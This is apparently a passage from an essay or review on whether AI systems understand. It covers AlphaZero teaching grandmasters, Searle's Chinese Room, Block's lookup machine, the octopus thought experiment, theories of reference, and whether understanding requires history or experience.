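| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

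Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work.

These results suggest that the grandmasters learned something, but it may not have been the concepts. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a copy that had studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters had no such comparison group. They may have just learned to look for strange moves, or the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players this experienced already look for non-obvious moves.

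It is also unclear whether the grandmasters came to understand chess or AlphaZero. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study was in effect a simulatability test. But a player who finds the best move will usually match AlphaZero, even without knowing anything about it. Testing the grandmasters on positions where AlphaZero goes wrong would distinguish understanding chess from understanding AlphaZero. The researchers could extract and teach a concept but found it hard to say exactly what its examples had in common, so at best they had passed the test of intervention.

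### How much of a model people need to understand

Jonas and Kording wanted an account of their chip at every level, and Gross and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer whole networks. Others think it is better to aim for enough understanding to serve a particular purpose. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that people understand a machine-learning system to the extent that they can use it successfully.

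Páez is replying to Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. On their view, a list of every weight and every step in a network explains why it labelled a picture as it did. Páez objects that such a list doesn't connect the weights to anything people can recognise in the picture. Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor supports him, since they had a complete list of its parts and connections and still had to look elsewhere for an explanation. His argument that nobody can verify the values inside a network is less convincing, because anyone who has the weights can read them, as Gross and colleagues did.

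Any explanation of a model has to leave things out. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who observes that an explanation perfectly faithful to a model would be the model itself. The disagreement is about what a researcher can safely omit. Zhu and colleagues say that this depends on who needs to understand, what they need to understand and why, though the truth does not depend on any of these. A therapist who uses the panic disorder model may need to know only which patients it tends to get wrong, while a developer who wants to remove a shortcut has to find what produces it.

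This seems right for most everyday uses, if people state the purpose beforehand. But some purposes leave very little that anyone can safely ignore. Suppose a regulator wants assurance that the model will never tell a patient to abruptly stop taking a drug. An account of 99% of the model's behaviour may not help, because that advice could lie in the other 1%. The case for full reverse-engineering is strongest here, since only an account that covers every input can rule that advice out. Gross and colleagues gave guarantees over every input, but only for networks that pick the largest of four numbers.

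## Objections that passing tests is not understanding

Several philosophers and linguists deny that what a system does or contains would settle whether it understands. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode both think it would, though they disagree about which evidence matters.

### The man in the Chinese Room

In 1980 some researchers said that a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale understood stories. Such a program could read a story about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of a restaurant without paying, and answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

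In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines carrying out by hand a computer program that answers questions about stories. People pass him a story and some questions in Chinese, along with rules in English that tell him which symbols to write in reply. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, nobody reading his answers can distinguish them from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle concludes that a computer running the program doesn't understand it either, since the computer has nothing that he lacks.

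Searle's Chinese room argument also applies to tests that look inside a system. The man in the room carries out every step of the program, so a researcher who traced his steps would find whatever structure the program has. If the program added numbers by treating them as angles on a circle, he would add them that way too. Searle claims that no program, however well organised, is enough for understanding, so neither Dr Decode's evidence nor Dr Benchmark's would convince Searle.

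The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the stores of symbols and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But something inside a person can have abilities that the person can't otherwise draw on. Someone who asks this man in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger gets the right answer, but if she asks him in English, he has no idea. His ignorance in English is therefore poor evidence about what the memorised system understands.

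Searle responds to this version of the reply that the only reason to credit the memorised system with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and whether passing is enough is the point in dispute. That is fair, but neither the reply nor the man's ignorance settles whether the system understands. Searle adds that the system seems to lack knowledge of what its words refer to. The English speaker knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system contains only rules about which squiggle follows which. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists another standard reply, which is to put the program in a robot that could see and handle hamburgers.

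### A machine that stores every conversation

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that only looks things up. The paper is about intelligence, but the example works equally well for understanding.

Block describes a machine that would pass any one-hour test by typed conversation but that he thinks would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Suppose a huge team lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what a particular person would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence because the programmers thought of every clever reply.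 He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board.

A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One way to expose the machine is to keep talking after the hour is up. Block answers that the programmers could store conversations as long as a human life, and that people can't go on for ever either. Saying that people could go on for ever if they never tired, forgot or died would be a claim about the mechanisms inside them, not about behaviour alone.

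Another reply is that the machine would be too big. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That allows

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The team could save space by storing a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Only her 50 sentences would then vary, but that still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds only about 10¹³ bits. Any real system that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

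Block's argument doesn't depend on whether the machine could be built, because a definition of intelligence should also give the right answer about imaginary cases. He adds that anyone who amends the definition to exclude machines that search enormous lists concedes his point, because the amendment puts a condition on how the system works inside.

He is right about that, but a tester loses very little by conceding it. She can limit how much the system may store and accept that her definition is no longer purely ability-based. She would still have to check for shortcuts, because the limit won't exclude everything she wants to exclude. Block points out that people in long conversations get bored, misread things and ramble, so a much smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most of them.

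### Whether text alone can give a system meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey with them:

M ⊆ E × I

People use expressions to convey intentions, and to understand an expression is to work out the intention it is being used to convey. A model trained only on text receives a great many expressions but none of the intentions behind them.

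Bender and Koller illustrate this objection with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can probably manage small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help, because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

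Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on text to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They asked GPT-2 for help with a bear attack, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models would do far better, so the prediction now looks wrong for advice given in words. It is still plausible for tasks such as picking a coconut out of a pile of objects. Many current models also learn from images or use tools, so an argument about text alone doesn't apply to them directly.

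Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that many words, such as "justice", don't get their meaning from things one could point at. A postage stamp could be made of glass or, for intelligent ants, of pheromones, because its relation to payment, letters and delivery is what makes it a stamp. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration, and it means something even to people who can't say what any of the three ultimately is. Piantadosi and Hill think that text contains such relations because people who had the concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements contain information about gravity. They conclude that researchers must examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has a concept, since they can't tell from its training data.

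But relations alone don't always determine what a word is about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have connected "water" with rain, rivers and thirst in the same way, yet they would have been talking about different liquids.

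Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word refers to something through its history. In their example, Luke's only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his one belief fits Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would say nothing about anyone. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on human writing may inherit this connection in the same way, though Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it belongs to the community.

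The two replies are more compatible than they may seem. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) applies Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it stands for, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. Piantadosi and Hill's relations among concepts are roughly an account of sense, and Mandelkern and Linzen's histories are an account of reference.

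Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that both replies fail because meaning also requires a speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention must have helped determine what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen respond to this kind of worry by pointing out that small children refer to things without elaborate intentions, and they leave open whether models can have simple ones.

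Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, inheriting reference is too easy to count as understanding. The word "metres" has the same history in LOOK-UP's table as in a physicist's notebook. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model whose words refer could be totally incompetent about the facts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a model's outputs, so even if they are right, a doctor would still need to know which outputs to trust.

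Part of this dispute can be tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Pavlick's view that researchers should settle it by studying whether models' representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that models trained on text learn much of how colours relate to one another, and can match these relations to real colours after a few examples. A tester could show a model which colours a few words stand for, then ask it to match the rest. If the model succeeded, very little contact with colours would have been enough to supply what the octopus lacked.

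### Alex and her double

Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over a series of sessions. The system has never met another woman, Alex B., but she is so similar to Alex that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is assuming that understanding requires the right causal history, meaning that a system's model or abilities must have come from the thing it is said to understand.

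No test of the system's present answers or internal activity could support the distinction, because the same system in the same state would have to pass the test for one woman and fail it for the other. The system would presumably predict Alex B.'s reactions as accurately as Alex's.

The history still matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the system. Until someone has compared the two women, the sessions are a reason to expect the system to be right about Alex but no reason to expect the same with Alex B., so success with her would be luck. Once someone has established that the women are alike, the same evidence supports trust in both cases, and the only remaining question is which woman the system's model is about.

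A program's history can determine what its output means when nothing else does. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that labels a picture "class 949". The label means "strawberry" because the people who prepared the training pictures used it for strawberries.

A tester can check a system's history by examining its training data and session records. It is harder to decide how direct the system's contact with the world must be. Chen and colleagues note that training on machine-generated data can improve a system's performance while weakening its connection to the world. Requiring very direct contact could therefore disqualify the better-performing of two systems.

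### Grief, love and experience

Chen and colleagues also discuss the view that some understanding requires experience. They quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter may use the word correctly, but she has never been in love. In a simpler example from Mitchell and Krakauer, a language model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. Understanding a friend's grief may likewise require knowing from experience what grief is like.

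This view has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, understanding love or grief means having an accurate internal model of it, and experience is how people acquire that model, perhaps the only way. In the stronger form, the experience itself is the understanding. Chen and colleagues find the weaker form more plausible.

The weaker form can be tested indirectly. Suppose bereaved people record which visits and messages helped them and which made things worse. Other people who have lost someone close, people who haven't, and the AI system then try to predict what they recorded. If the bereaved predictors do better than the people without such a loss, experience has probably taught them something useful. If the system does as well as the bereaved predictors, it has learned to make these predictions without such a loss.

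The stronger form of the objection holds that a system that feels nothing does not understand grief, however well it predicts or comforts. There is no accepted test for whether a system feels anything, because researchers don't agree on what experience is or how to measure it. We judge whether other people feel grief mostly by what they tell us and how much they resemble us. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of grief and could produce a moving one whether or not it felt anything. Examining the model's internals doesn't help yet either. Researchers might find a feature that becomes active when the model processes text about a funeral, but this would show only that the model represents grief.

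The stronger form may matter to users even if it adds nothing to a system's abilities. Chen and colleagues mention the "artificial empathy paradox", in which empathy loses its perceived value once people realise that a machine produced it.

### Dropping the word

Other critics think people should stop asking whether AI systems understand. Mitchell and Krakauer report one scholar's view that intelligence, agency and, by extension, understanding are the wrong categories for language models, which are more like libraries or encyclopedias. Queloz and Beckmann describe two similar positions. "Deflationists" think talk of statistics and matrix multiplication is enough, and "indifferentists" don't much care how a model works as long as its outputs are good.

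Queloz and Beckmann reply with what they call the reintroduction argument. A mathematical description of a model is equally true whether the model's diagnosis is excellent or ludicrous, so a doctor can't use it to decide which diagnoses to trust. She could call everything the model does "pattern-matching", but she would still have to separate patterns in how a disease produces its symptoms from patterns in how people write about medicine. To do that, she might ask whether the diagnosis depends on what really makes a difference to the disease, whether the model's success extends to new cases, whether its answers fit together, or whether it has found a rule behind its examples. Philosophers have proposed each of these as an account of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

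This is a good argument against indifference, but it is less convincing against someone who would ask all the doctor's questions and avoid the word "understanding". A mercury thermometer may have been right every day for ten years in a kitchen, but an explorer who wants to take it to the Arctic also has to know how it works, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. She can judge whether its internal process will stay reliable in new conditions without supposing that the thermometer understands temperature.

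Queloz and Beckmann could answer that a thermometer does only one thing, whereas a doctor may want a model to diagnose, explain and recommend treatment. The concept of understanding links these abilities, but Queloz and Beckmann warn against inferring one from another in language models. Having one word for all these abilities helps the doctor less if they often occur separately. Queloz and Beckmann also define understanding in terms of sound circuitry, which is already close to a claim about reliable mechanisms.

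The argument therefore shows that the doctor needs finer distinctions than a benchmark score provides, and some reason to expect past success to continue, but not that she needs the concept of understanding. Dr A could write "predicts" instead of "understands" in her claim about panic disorder, and the test would be the same. The better reason for keeping the word is that companies will go on saying their products understand people, and a tester who refuses to define it can't show that those claims are wrong.

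### Which objections can become conditions

Suppose a company claims that its AI therapist understands Alex's grief. The company can answer these objections by adding conditions that the system could fail to meet. It can answer Block by limiting how much the system may store. It can answer Bender and Koller by requiring the system to connect words with things, for instance by recognising people and places Alex has described when they appear in her photographs. It can meet the demand for the right history with records showing that the system learned about Alex from Alex.

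Hattiangadi and Schoubye's demand for intentions could become a condition in an operational definition if they accepted some internal state of a model as an intention. Schüle notes that language models represent "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Researchers could look for a similar difference in how a model represents the two meanings of "bat" and check whether that difference controls what the model writes next. If no internal state could count as an intention, researchers would have nothing to look for.

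The company can't usefully add experience as a condition until someone finds a way to measure it. Meanwhile, it can state that it does not claim the system feels grief.

Searle rejects defining understanding by such tests at all. He would say that running a program is not enough for understanding, however many conditions the program meets. In his view, a machine could understand only if it had causal powers equal to those of the brain. Having those powers could be another condition if anyone knew what they were, but Searle gives no procedure for detecting them.
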